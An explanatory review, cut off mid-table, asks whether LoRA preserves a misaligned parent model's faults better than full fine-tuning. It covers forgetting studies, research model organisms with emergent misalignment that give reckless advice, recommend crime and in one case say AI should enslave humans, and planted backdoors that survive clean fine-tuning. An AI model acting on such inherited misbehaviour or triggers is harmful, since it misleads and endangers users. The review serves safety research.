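# Whether LoRA and other parameter-efficient fine-tuning preserve a parent model's misalignment

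## How a fine-tuned model inherits its parent's behavior

In fine-tuning, a developer takes a released model (the parent) and trains it further on examples of some task to produce a new model (the derivative). Full fine-tuning can change every weight of the parent, while parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) changes or adds only a small number of parameters. In the most common form of PEFT, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the developer keeps the parent's weights fixed and trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter. Developers fine-tune to keep the parent's abilities, but the derivative can also inherit the parent's faults, and the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning may affect how many it inherits.

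Suppose a developer is building a customer-service assistant for an online shop. The developer downloads a 14-billion-parameter chat model from Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, and trains a LoRA adapter on a few thousand past conversations about refunds and late parcels. The developer doesn't know that researchers had trained this model to misbehave so they could study it. The model sometimes responds to innocent questions by giving reckless medical or financial advice or recommending a crime. After the shop's training, the assistant handles refunds well, but it may still give harmful advice if a customer asks how to make money quickly.

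Researchers have directly compared LoRA with full fine-tuning for planted triggers in text classifiers and for toxic language. There is less evidence on whether LoRA makes harmful replies more likely than full fine-tuning does when the parent misbehaves broadly, as the shop's does, and some of that evidence is indirect.

The shop is invented, but models like its parent exist. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of them, published on Hugging Face for other researchers to use. Warnings about a model may not reach later users. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 1.86 million models on the site and found that only 67% had a model card, the document that describes a model's use, limits and risks. A derivative's card also tends to be shorter and more formulaic than its parent's.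 One IBM model had a family tree of 147 models over five generations, and a developer who uses a fifth-generation model may know little about the first. None of these figures measures how often developers unknowingly build on a misbehaving parent.

LoRA freezes the parent's weights and trains an update that is added to them. The fine-tuned model's behavior depends on the total, so freezing the parent's weights does not guarantee that its misalignment survives. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, but it moves each one only as far as the training examples push it, so the misalignment may remain.

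### Full fine-tuning

*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced the method, describes full fine-tuning as starting from the parent's weights, Φ₀, and repeatedly adjusting them to make the next word of the example replies more probable. The fine-tuned weights are Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where the change ΔΦ contains as many numbers as Φ₀.

Fine-tuning minimizes a loss summed over only the developer's examples. The shop's examples are about parcels and refunds. None of them rewards or penalizes advice about making money, so any change in that advice is a side effect of learning to talk about parcels and refunds. Further training that does not target the misbehavior in question is called untargeted training. LoRA normally uses the same objective as full fine-tuning, so it does not target the misbehavior either. The two methods differ in which changes they can make to the model's weights.

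### LoRA, step by step

For each weight matrix W that the developer chooses to adapt, LoRA substitutes

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Training freezes the d × k matrix W and adjusts only B, a d × r matrix, and A, an r × k matrix. Given an input x, the layer still computes Wx. It also uses A to reduce x to r numbers and B to expand them into a vector the same size as Wx, then multiplies that vector by α/r and adds it to Wx.

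LoRA training starts with random values in A and zeros in B. The product BA is therefore zero, so the fine-tuned model begins as an exact copy of the parent, including its faults. Full fine-tuning begins from the same copy. Only B changes at the first step, because the gradient for A is multiplied by B and is therefore zero. If A also started at zero, neither matrix would ever change.

The rank, r, is the number of independent directions the update can use. At rank 16, the trained adapter can only add some mixture of 16 output directions to what the frozen matrix produces, whatever the input. Hu and colleagues found that even a rank of one or two was enough for some tasks on GPT-3, whose matrices have a full rank as high as 12,288. They also point out that LoRA approaches full fine-tuning as the rank rises, and can express roughly the same changes when every matrix has a full-rank adapter.

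An adapter's low rank does not prevent it from removing a parent's misbehavior either. If the misbehavior depended entirely on one rank-1 component of one weight matrix, a rank-1 adapter could learn the negative of that component and cancel it exactly. Real misbehavior is unlikely to be so concentrated, and training on conversations about refunds is unlikely to produce this cancellation. But because it is possible, freezing the parent's weights does not guarantee that the misbehavior survives fine-tuning.

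The constant α sets how strongly the update counts. Hu and colleagues set it to the first rank they tried and did not tune it. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, an experimental comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning, uses α = 32, so the multiplier α/r is 2 at rank 16 and one eighth at rank 256. Dividing by r averages the r rank-1 pieces that sum to BA, so that a developer can change the rank without having to search again for a good learning rate. In the Thinking Machines experiments, the learning curves for different ranks were nearly identical early in training.

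A rank-16 adapter for a 4096 × 4096 matrix has 0.78% as many parameters as the matrix itself. The matrix has 16,777,216 weights, while A and B each have 16 × 4096 = 65,536 parameters, or 131,072 together. The adapter's parameter count grows in proportion to its rank, so at rank 256 it would be 12.5% of the matrix's.

The savings can be much larger for a whole model, because developers don't have to adapt every matrix. Hu and colleagues put rank-4 adapters on two kinds of matrix in the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This cut the file stored for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, and the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

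The matrices that receive adapters have changed since then. A transformer, the standard design for language models, alternates attention matrices, which move information between positions in a text, with MLP matrices, which process each position separately. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, and many later papers did the same. Thinking Machines Lab got better results with adapters on every layer, and traced the gain to the MLP. On Llama 3.1 8B, MLP adapters with 0.24 billion parameters beat attention adapters with 0.25 billion, so adapter size does not explain the difference.

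A matrix without a LoRA adapter is identical in the parent and the derivative. This matters when reading older results on inheritance, because one paper may use LoRA in a way that leaves all of the parent's MLP matrices unchanged, while another adjusts every matrix in the model.

### Other parameter-efficient methods

QLoRA compresses the parent's frozen weights to low precision, usually four bits each, and trains ordinary LoRA matrices on top. The compression rounds the weights slightly, so the frozen part is a close but not exact copy of the original.

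Prompt tuning keeps all of the model's weights fixed and trains a short sequence of vectors placed before the input. These vectors act as a prompt but need not correspond to any words. P-tuning also trains prompt vectors, but it generates them with a small extra network and can insert them at several points in the input. Its usual parameter-efficient form also keeps the model's weights fixed.

IA3 trains vectors that scale the keys and values in attention and the intermediate activations in the MLP. The weight matrices stay fixed.

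Prompt methods add a learned prefix to the parent model and leave its weights unchanged. The prefix can still change the model's replies a great deal, so these methods don't necessarily preserve more of the parent's behavior than other parameter-efficient methods do.

LoRA is by far the most widely used PEFT technique. Hugging Face's *Beyond LoRA* (2026) examined 20,834 model cards that mention exactly one PEFT technique and found that 98.4% of them mention LoRA. The company, which maintains the most widely used PEFT software, doubts that quality alone explains this, because LoRA came early and has the most tutorials and the best support in other tools. The same post lists greater resistance to forgetting among the advantages of PEFT, though this is a drawback when developers want the model to forget a fault.

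### How common adapters are

The Hugging Face table *hf derivatives monthly* sorts derivatives of models from 20 large makers by type. Adapters make up 94,320 of the 134,553 derivatives (70%) of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. Across all 20 makers, adapters make up 225,716 of 423,899 derivatives (53%).

The table is undated, but its Qwen total suggests that it dates from around the middle of 2026, if all three available counts use similar methods. Hugging Face's March *State of Open Source* report (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives. A later Hugging Face report, quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 and described growth through July.

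The overall share may overstate how common adapters are among language models, because it includes image generators, where nearly all derivatives are adapters (37,779 of 38,823 for Black Forest Labs' models). Among derivatives of Meta's models, ordinary fine-tunes outnumber adapters 21,056 to 13,225. But the table may undercount the models that LoRA produced, because a developer can merge an adapter by adding its update to the parent's weights, then publish the result as an ordinary model and list it as a fine-tune.

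Public adapters also vary in rank and in which parts of the model they adapt. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) describes a search of the hub, which by then held hundreds of thousands of LoRAs, for usable ones trained on Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct. The 958 that passed the filters differed in both respects. An experiment with one rank and one choice of layers therefore covers only some of the kinds of adapters people publish.

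LoRA is widely used partly because it is convenient. According to *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), turning it on takes two extra commands in the standard software. It also saves memory, since many adapters can share one loaded copy of the parent. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) describes an unnamed company that runs hundreds of adapters across hundreds of products with millions of customers. A fault in a parent shared by that many products could reach all of them at once if the adapters don't remove it.

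### What a derivative can inherit

Inherited misalignment is harmful or unintended behavior that a fine-tuned model has because its parent had it. Some training data can make even an aligned model misbehave, so careful researchers also apply the same fine-tuning to an aligned parent as a control and compare the two fine-tuned models.

A backdoor is a planted behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained a small model to sort prompts into attempted attacks and harmless requests, with a few poisoned examples containing a trigger phrase mixed into the training data. The model classified about 96% of ordinary prompts correctly. When the phrase was placed in front, it labeled every attack harmless, giving an attack success rate (the share of triggered inputs that produce the planted output)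 of 100%. Lelle put the backdoor in the adapter and left the parent clean, whereas inheritance concerns a clean adapter on a parent that already has a backdoor.

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehavior that a model acquires from fine-tuning on narrowly harmful examples. Researchers first saw it in models they had trained to write insecure code, some of which said that AI should enslave humans. Turner, Soligo and colleagues got a stronger effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. They asked each model eight open-ended questions and had GPT-4o score the replies for alignment and coherence. Their 32-billion-parameter Qwen models gave coherent but misaligned replies 18 to 39% of the time, compared with 6% for the most misaligned earlier open model, trained on insecure code.

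How broadly the misbehavior generalizes is disputed. A commenter on the work objected that bad medical advice and bad life advice are closely related, and that the much weaker effect of insecure code suggests misbehavior does not spread easily between domains. The researchers replied that going from recommending the wrong vitamin to advising someone to murder their husband is a considerable jump. For inheritance, whether the effect counts as broad matters less than the fact that these models misbehave on topics a later developer's training data will probably never cover, such as the request for quick money from the shop's customer.

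A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study the misbehavior. The Qwen model with the bad medical advice and the shop's parent model are both examples. A high rate of misbehavior makes a model organism more useful for studying inheritance, because a fall from 40% to 20% can be detected in a modest number of replies, while a fall from 6% to 3% can be indistinguishable from noise.

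### Erased, suppressed or unchanged

Fine-tuning can leave an inherited behavior in one of three states.

- Erased: the derivative misbehaves no more than the clean control does, and efforts to bring the behavior back fail. Such efforts include variants of the trigger, unusual prompts and a little further training.
- Suppressed but recoverable: ordinary tests find nothing, but one of those efforts restores the behavior.
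- Unchanged: the derivative misbehaves about as often as the parent did, under the same conditions.

Measured rates often fall between these outcomes. If a behavior's rate drops from 40% to 15%, for example, the behavior was neither erased nor fully preserved. Erasure is the hardest of the three to establish. An experimenter can show that a behavior came back, but a failure to revive it may only mean that nobody tried the right prompt.

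Hu and colleagues note that anyone with a LoRA adapter can subtract its update, BA, from the fine-tuned weights to get back the parent's original weights, W. If that counted as recovering the parent's misalignment, the misalignment could never count as erased in a LoRA derivative, however well the derivative behaved in use. It is fairer to test the derivative with the adapter in place and treat the adapter's removal as a separate risk.

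The shop probably couldn't distinguish the three states with its own checks. If its developer tests the assistant on two hundred refund questions, the parent's tendency to give bad advice may never show, even if it is fully intact. A backdoor is even harder to catch because it has no visible effect without the trigger.

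## How much LoRA learns and forgets compared with full fine-tuning

LoRA is expected to preserve more of a parent model than full fine-tuning does, mainly because of research on forgetting, the loss of old abilities as a model learns a new task. Most of that research treats forgetting as damage, but forgetting would be welcome if it removed the parent's misbehavior.

### The original comparison

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256, with adapters on every attention and MLP matrix. They trained Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, on code and on mathematics. For each subject, they ran continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of raw text and, separately, instruction tuning on 73 to 103 million tokens of questions and answers, with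 up to 16 passes through the data.

The researchers measured learning by having the models write Python programs for the 164 problems in HumanEval and solve the grade-school word problems in GSM8K. They measured forgetting by averaging the models' accuracy on three multiple-choice tests unrelated to code or calculation, where a higher average means less forgetting. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most plausible continuation of an everyday event. In WinoGrande, it chooses what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, and in ARC-Challenge, it answers school science questions.

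| Training | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 0.617 (rank 256) | 0.545 |
| Code, instruction tuning | 0.509 (rank 64) | 0.414 |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 0.616 (rank 256) | 0.613 |
| Mathematics, instruction tuning | 0.567 (rank 256) | 0.559 |

These scores are from the end of training or close to it. In code pretraining, the rank-256 model scored 0.644 after its first 0.25 billion tokens and had lost about 3 points by the end, while full fine-tuning ended about 10 points below 0.644. Lower ranks forgot even less (0.626 at rank 64 and 0.635 at rank 16). In mathematics, LoRA and full fine-tuning scored almost the same.

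LoRA also learned less. After 20 billion tokens of code, the rank-256 LoRA model solved 22.4% of the HumanEval problems, while the fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3%. In mathematics pretraining, the best LoRA model reached 20.3% on GSM8K, compared with 29.3% for full fine-tuning. The highest-rank LoRA models matched or nearly matched full fine-tuning only in instruction tuning.

### Forgetting less by learning less

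A model that hardly changes in training will keep nearly all of its old abilities, whatever the training method. So LoRA's better scores could simply mean that it changed the parent less. Biderman and colleagues raise this problem and ask whether LoRA can reach the same skill at the new task with less forgetting. Answering that requires comparing models that have learned the task about equally well, even if one needed more training. Their appendix has the scores for such a comparison, and all the LoRA scores used here are for rank 256.

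| Training | Model | New task | Old abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | LoRA, 20 billion tokens | 0.224 | 0.617 |
| | Full, 4 billion tokens | 0.218 | 0.599 |
| Code, instruction tuning | LoRA, 4 epochs | 0.498 | 0.631 |
| | Full, 8 epochs | 0.497 | 0.446 |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | LoRA, 16 billion tokens | 0.203 | 0.620 |
| | Full, 4 billion tokens | 0.224 | 0.629 |
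| Mathematics, instruction tuning | LoRA, 4 epochs | 0.625 | 0.599 |
| | Full, 2 epochs | 0.641 | 0.599 |

In code pretraining, LoRA retains more old abilities than full fine-tuning mostly because it learns less. When the two are compared at equal skill in the new task, the gap falls from 7.2 points to 1.8. In code instruction tuning, LoRA still leads by more than 18 points at equal skill, so learning less can't explain that gap. In mathematics, full fine-tuning learns more while forgetting the same amount or less. Biderman and colleagues conclude that LoRA can offer the better trade-off for code and full fine-tuning for mathematics, and that the differences between datasets make it hard to say whether the two methods trade off learning and forgetting in fundamentally different ways.

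In code instruction tuning, LoRA also reduced forgetting more than weight decay or dropout, two standard regularization methods that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. Models trained with either method learned and forgot about as much as those trained with plain full fine-tuning, while rank-256 LoRA learned as much and forgot far less.

Other researchers have found that LoRA has no advantage in forgetting when it learns as much as full fine-tuning. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which the two methods taught Qwen2.5-1.5B almost exactly the same number of new answers on each of four question sets. Forgetting on medical questions was 46.5% with full fine-tuning and 50.4% with LoRA, and on school science it was 9.3% with full fine-tuning and 8.4% with LoRA. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) also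 reports comparable forgetting for the two methods. Its explanation is that the models could already translate well, so the training didn't have to change them much, whereas code and mathematics require a larger change. This explanation fits the code results of Biderman and colleagues better than their mathematics results, where the gap between the two methods was also small.

### Equal accuracy and less forgetting

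Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, tried to control for how well each model learned its task. They trained RoBERTa-base, a small text-classification model, on six tasks, using full fine-tuning and LoRA at ranks from 1 to 64, until the models were about equally accurate. On one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, full fine-tuning reached 87.5% accuracy and the LoRA models 86.8 to 87.4%. To measure forgetting, they tested how well each model predicted missing words in a sample of RoBERTa's pretraining text. Full fine-tuning caused more forgetting than LoRA for all six tasks.

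On two of the tasks, both tests of common sense, LoRA matched full fine-tuning's accuracy less closely than the paper suggests, with the rank-64 model trailing by more than 3 points. On the other four, every LoRA model came within about a point. The result therefore holds up reasonably well for small classifiers. For larger models, Shuttleworth and colleagues used the Llama checkpoints that Biderman and colleagues had released, which had not all learned equally well.

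### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth and colleagues also looked in the weights for a cause of the forgetting. They used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of rank-1 pieces. Each piece maps one input direction to one output direction (its singular vectors). Its singular value gives its strength, so the pieces with the largest singular values have the most effect on the matrix's output.

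After full fine-tuning, the strongest directions in each matrix were nearly the same as in the parent. LoRA had added new ones, which were strong but resembled nothing in the parent's matrix. Shuttleworth and colleagues named them intruder dimensions. Formally, a singular vector y of the fine-tuned matrix is an intruder dimension if

maxᵢ cos(y, xᵢ) < ε

where the xᵢ are the singular vectors of the parent's matrix and ε is a threshold that the researcher chooses. The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. It may seem odd that a vector can be almost perpendicular to every one of a full set of axes, but in a space of 4,096 dimensions it can lean equally toward all of them and have a cosine of only 1/64 with each.

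Fully fine-tuned models almost never had an intruder among the ten strongest directions of each matrix. Llama-2-7B had intruders after LoRA training at ranks up to 256, but a mathematics model with rank 2048, whose update was no longer very low in rank, had none.

To test whether intruder dimensions cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened only the strongest one in each matrix. In the rank-256 mathematics model, reducing these to 30% of their strength undid a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. When they instead weakened one of the parent's own directions of similar strength, forgetting increased. Intruder dimensions therefore seem to cause much of the forgetting and contribute little to the new skill, at least at the strength that training gives them.

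LoRA's advantage disappeared at high learning rates, where each training step moves the weights further. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters on the sentence task at several learning rates. Higher rates produced more intruders and more forgetting, with a rank correlation of 0.97 between the two, and at the highest rates LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning did. Test accuracy had no clear relation to the number of intruders, so a developer who checks only the new task would not notice them. Fixing the scaling constant α at 8, instead of setting it to twice the rank, left accuracy about the same but increased forgetting.

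Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, worked out when intruders appear. Suppose a developer multiplies a trained adapter's update by a strength s, where s = 1 is the adapter as trained. For each matrix, their theory predicts the first intruder at

s* = θ̄ / (γσ₁(BA))

Here γ is the usual multiplier α/r, σ₁(BA) is the largest singular value of the adapter's matrix product BA, and θ̄ is a critical strength that depends only on the parent's matrix. If s* is below 1, the adapter should have an intruder in that matrix without being scaled up. Full fine-tuning avoids intruders because it spreads its change over so many directions that none reaches the threshold.

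Xie and Alanwar tested the formula on 18 adapters. It distinguished matrices with intruders from those without, with an average score of 0.89, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It also predicted the threshold within a factor of two for 82% of matrices, but assigning every matrix its adapter's median threshold did as well, so this is weaker evidence. The location and shape of an update can affect forgetting much more than its size does. When the researchers changed different layers by equal amounts, layers above the threshold caused up to 240 times as much forgetting as layers below it.

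The share of layers with intruders varied widely by parent model. At rank 256, it was zero for OLMo-2, 8 to 17% for Qwen and Llama, and 91% for Mistral. The Mistral adapter was close to collapse. Doubling its strength raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text (roughly the number of equally likely next words it is choosing among) from 9.7 to 9,092. A finding about what LoRA preserves in one model family may therefore not hold in another, even at the same rank.

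### The effect of the learning rate

The learning rate is another possible explanation for LoRA's advantage. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), tiny models first learned English and then trained on Spanish until they all reached the same loss. Those with lower learning rates in the Spanish phase needed more steps but forgot less English, although further reductions helped less. The learning rate therefore affected forgetting even when the models had learned Spanish equally well, as measured by loss. According to *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026), models with very long pretraining are also more prone to forget old features as they learn new ones.

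In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) challenged the claim that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning. They trained GPT-2 small on instructions, mathematics and code, and Llama-2-7B on mathematics, using both methods at a range of learning rates, and measured learning and forgetting at many points during training. When full fine-tuning used the same optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) as pretraining, for every LoRA checkpoint there was a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less.

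When Liu and colleagues kept only the learning rate that gave each method its best score on the new task, they reproduced the earlier finding that LoRA forgets less. They argue that the two results are compatible, because full fine-tuning can also learn less and forget less if the developer lowers the rate. Biderman and colleagues had chosen one rate for each method in each setting. In their tests, full fine-tuning kept at least 90% of its best score at two other learning rates in code and three in mathematics, whereas LoRA did so at none. A lower rate might have preserved some of the model's old abilities under full fine-tuning with little loss of skill on the new task.

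The same objection applies to Shuttleworth and colleagues, who used a single learning rate for full fine-tuning. Their LoRA and fully fine-tuned models were about equally accurate, but full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate might have reached the same accuracy with less forgetting.

Liu and colleagues' Llama experiment covered only mathematics, where Biderman and colleagues had also found that full fine-tuning had the better trade-off. Liu and colleagues did not test a 7-billion-parameter model on code, the setting where the earlier study had found LoRA's largest advantage, so the code result at that scale has no direct rebuttal.

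In code pretraining, Biderman and colleagues list the same learning rate for LoRA and full fine-tuning, although LoRA usually needs a much higher one. A rate that is too low would make LoRA learn less and forget less, which may explain part of the difference between the two methods in that setting.

The narrower finding may be more useful to a developer like the shop's. The shop would choose its learning rate by how well the assistant handles refunds, and would have no reason to search for the full fine-tuning run that forgets least. LoRA has tended to forget less than full fine-tuning when the learning rate is chosen this way. But this finding reflects how people usually train models, and a developer could get a different result by changing the learning rate.

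### What remains of "learns less"

Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at LoRA ranks from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate in every condition. On small and medium-sized sets of instructions and reasoning examples, LoRA with enough rank matched full fine-tuning step for step. Most developers use datasets like these, so when a parent's misbehavior survives their LoRA training, it usually can't be explained by LoRA learning less than full fine-tuning.

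The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times that for full fine-tuning (9.8 times in a fit across 14 models). For runs of about a hundred steps or fewer, the ratio may be nearer 15. A developer who switches from full fine-tuning to LoRA and keeps the same learning rate will probably undertrain the adapter.

*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) shows how much the learning rate can affect this comparison. At learning rates fixed in advance, full fine-tuning scored 84.6% and LoRA 82.6% on classifying prompts as safe or unsafe. A search then showed that both rates were four times too high. This had lowered LoRA's score by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2, a difference large enough to account for the whole gap.

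LoRA falls behind when the data contain more information than the adapter can hold. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that a model can store about two bits per parameter, and that a typical dataset contains about one bit per token. If the shop has 3,000 conversations of 500 tokens each, that makes 1.5 million tokens, or about 1.5 million bits. Even a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million parameters and could hold about 6 million bits, so capacity shouldn't limit the shop. In code pretraining, by contrast, 20 billion tokens contain perhaps 20 billion bits, while a rank-256 adapter on every layer of the same model has 0.70 billion parameters and could hold only about 1.4 billion bits.

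Beyond that point, learning slows but does not stop. In some experiments, LoRA also does worse than full fine-tuning when batches are large, meaning the model processes many examples before each update, and a higher rank does not help.

Reinforcement learning needs far less capacity. The model produces answers and receives a reward for good ones, so each attempt provides about one bit of information, however long it is. Thinking Machines Lab trained models on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, or about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter can store many times that amount, and in these experiments it did as well as full fine-tuning.

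Limited capacity doesn't explain all of Biderman and colleagues' results. By the same arithmetic, a rank-64 adapter could hold around 350 million bits, or nearly five for each of the 73 million tokens in the code instruction data. Yet after four epochs, the model trained with that adapter solved 41.7% of the HumanEval problems, against 47.0% for full fine-tuning. One possible reason is that Thinking Machines Lab measured how well models predicted text, while Biderman and colleagues tested whether the models' programs worked. Small differences in prediction could add up over a whole program.

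Even Biderman and colleagues found little difference in learning on general chat data, which is closer to what the shop has. They trained Llama-2-7B on a broad mixture of conversations, mathematics and other tasks. LoRA at rank 16 matched full fine-tuning on a conversation benchmark, though the benchmark has only 80 questions. Forgetting was mild. Full fine-tuning had forgotten less than LoRA after two epochs, but by the sixth it had forgotten the most. In a short run on ordinary conversations, the choice of method might make little difference to forgetting.

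### Making LoRA forget less

LoRA still causes forgetting, and several groups have tried to reduce it. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K with a rank-16 adapter and measured forgetting on the same three tests that Biderman and colleagues used. Ordinary LoRA scored 60.9% on those tests and solved 24.8% of the mathematics problems. Their method, LaLoRA, scored 64.9% on the tests and solved 24.0% of the problems.

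Before training, LaLoRA runs the model on a few batches of text that stand in for the parent's original data. It then uses a Laplace approximation to estimate how sharply the loss would rise if each adapter weight changed. During training, it penalizes changes to the weights that affect the loss most and leaves the others nearly free to change. By setting the strength of the penalty, the developer chooses how much new skill to give up to preserve old abilities.

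With a cruder penalty that restrains all the adapter's weights equally, the model kept even more of its old abilities (65.7%) but solved only 18.4% of the mathematics problems. The original confound therefore reappears, since the model may have forgotten less because it learned less.

Xie and Alanwar's threshold leads to another remedy, which is to limit the strength of the update in each layer so that fewer intruders form. When they did this, forgetting fell by 62% in the most fragile model they tested, and performance on the new task did not drop.

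These methods are a clear improvement for a developer whose parent model is well aligned. If the parent is misaligned, they could also preserve its misbehavior. Whether LaLoRA would do so probably depends on the text used in its first stage. Sliwa and colleagues used common-sense questions and found that protecting performance on one set of questions also helped on the others. They did not test whether the protection extends to a tendency to give reckless advice.

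### From forgotten knowledge to forgotten misalignment

These experiments all measured how well models answer test questions or predict text, and none started from a misaligned parent. They support the prediction that if the shop trained its assistant once with LoRA and once with full fine-tuning, using the learning rate that worked best for refunds each time, the LoRA version would be somewhat more likely to keep giving harmful advice. The prediction could fail for several reasons.

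The shop's parent model may be able to pick the sensible investment on a multiple-choice test and still recommend the reckless one in conversation. Training could weaken that ability without changing the tendency to give reckless advice, or do the reverse. The closest measure of behavior in this research comes from Biderman and colleagues, who counted the distinct programs that each model wrote in 50 attempts at a problem. LoRA models kept more of the original model's variety than fully fine-tuned ones did. This suggests that LoRA preserves habits as well as knowledge, but variety in Python programs is very different from a disposition to recommend crime.

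Forgetting is also very uneven. In the Qwen experiment, the same method and settings produced about five times as much forgetting on medical questions as on school science. An average over a few benchmarks is therefore weak evidence about a behavior they don't test. The unevenness may depend partly on how much the old and new tasks overlap. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) reports that when two tasks depend on nearly perpendicular directions in the weights, forgetting is almost the same at every rank from 1 to 32, although the pattern was only approximate on real benchmarks. If conversations about refunds overlap little with advice about money, the adapter's rank may hardly affect whether the bad advice survives, but nobody has measured that overlap for a model like the shop's parent.

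The origin of the behavior may also matter. The parent learned common sense and science from pretraining on an enormous amount of text, but its misbehavior came from a brief fine-tuning run. The best analogy is therefore experiments that train a model on several tasks in turn and test how well it retains the earlier ones, and their results conflict.

Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next task. LoRA lost the earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning did, and the lowest ranks lost them fastest, because each task left its own intruder dimensions behind. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar experiment with the older model BERT, in which average forgetting was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA. But LoRA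 also finished with a lower average accuracy, 59.5% against 64.5%, so it may have forgotten less partly because it had learned less. If the first result carries over to misbehavior, repeated rounds of LoRA training and merging, as might happen over several generations of models, could weaken the original model's misbehavior faster than full fine-tuning would.

A falling rate of misbehavior can also be misleading. Researchers who study emergent misalignment usually count a misaligned reply only if it is also coherent. If full fine-tuning damaged the model enough to make its replies incoherent, the count would drop even though the model's advice had not improved.

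Researchers have directly measured how well backdoors survive clean fine-tuning, and some have traced that survival to the same spectral properties of the weights. An equivalent test for broad misalignment would train one misaligned parent with both LoRA and full fine-tuning at several learning rates, then compare how often the resulting models misbehave when they are equally good at the new task.

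## Whether a parent's backdoor survives clean fine-tuning

Backdoors allow the most direct test of whether LoRA preserves a parent's misbehavior better than full fine-tuning. Researchers plant a backdoor in a parent model, then fine-tune copies of it on clean data, as an unsuspecting developer would, using a different method for each copy. They measure the attack success rate of each fine-tuned copy. The copies share a parent and a training set, so a difference in that rate should come from the method or its settings.

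*Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gan et al., 2024) contains the first such comparison between full fine-tuning and several PEFT methods. The parents were text classifiers based on BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA-7B, tested mainly on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews that a model must label positive or negative. Full fine-tuning on a different set of film reviews had given each parent a backdoor that made it label inputs containing the trigger as negative. The attack success rate was above 95% before clean fine-tuning.

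When the trigger was a fixed sentence, the backdoor in LLaMA still worked on 100% of triggered inputs after clean training with LoRA, prompt tuning or P-tuning, but on only 14.19% after full fine-tuning. The LoRA classifier labeled 96.10% of ordinary reviews correctly, compared with 94.01% for the fully fine-tuned one, so the backdoor did not survive simply because LoRA learned less. The gap in backdoor success was almost as wide on RoBERTa (87.09% with LoRA and 9.35% with full fine-tuning) but narrower on BERT (100% and 68.24%).

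Clean reviews do not contain the trigger, so fine-tuning on them can weaken the backdoor only as a side effect. Zhao and colleagues think PEFT weakens the backdoor less than full fine-tuning does because it trains so few parameters.

Some of the backdoors were triggered by a sentence structure instead of a specific word or sentence. That structure could also occur in clean reviews, where the correct labels would contradict the backdoor. On SST-2, LoRA reduced the success rate of these backdoors to between 71% and 79%, while backdoors triggered by a rare word still worked at least 99.7% of the time. LoRA can therefore weaken a planted behavior when the new data include examples that contradict it.

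The number of trained parameters may matter too. P-tuning v1 trains prompt vectors only at the model's input, while P-tuning v2 trains them at every layer and so trains more parameters. On RoBERTa, the attack success rate across the three kinds of trigger averaged 90.43% after P-tuning v1 and 58.83% after P-tuning v2. On BERT, the two versions differed by only about four percentage points.

A classifier that never had a backdoor would still score above zero on this measure, because it makes ordinary mistakes. RoBERTa mislabels about 5% of clean reviews, so the 9.35% that remained after full fine-tuning is close to what a clean model might produce. Zhao and colleagues do not report the rate for a clean control, which would have shown whether the backdoor still had any effect.

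### Other tasks and models

The advantage of full fine-tuning varied a great deal by task. Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment on CR, a set of customer reviews of products, and on CoLA, in which the model judges whether a sentence is acceptable English. Averaged over the three models and three kinds of trigger, the attack success rates after clean fine-tuning were:

| New task | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
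|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 43.4% | 89.8% |
| CR (product reviews) | 65.5% | 96.0% |
| CoLA (acceptable English) | 79.2% | 80.7% |

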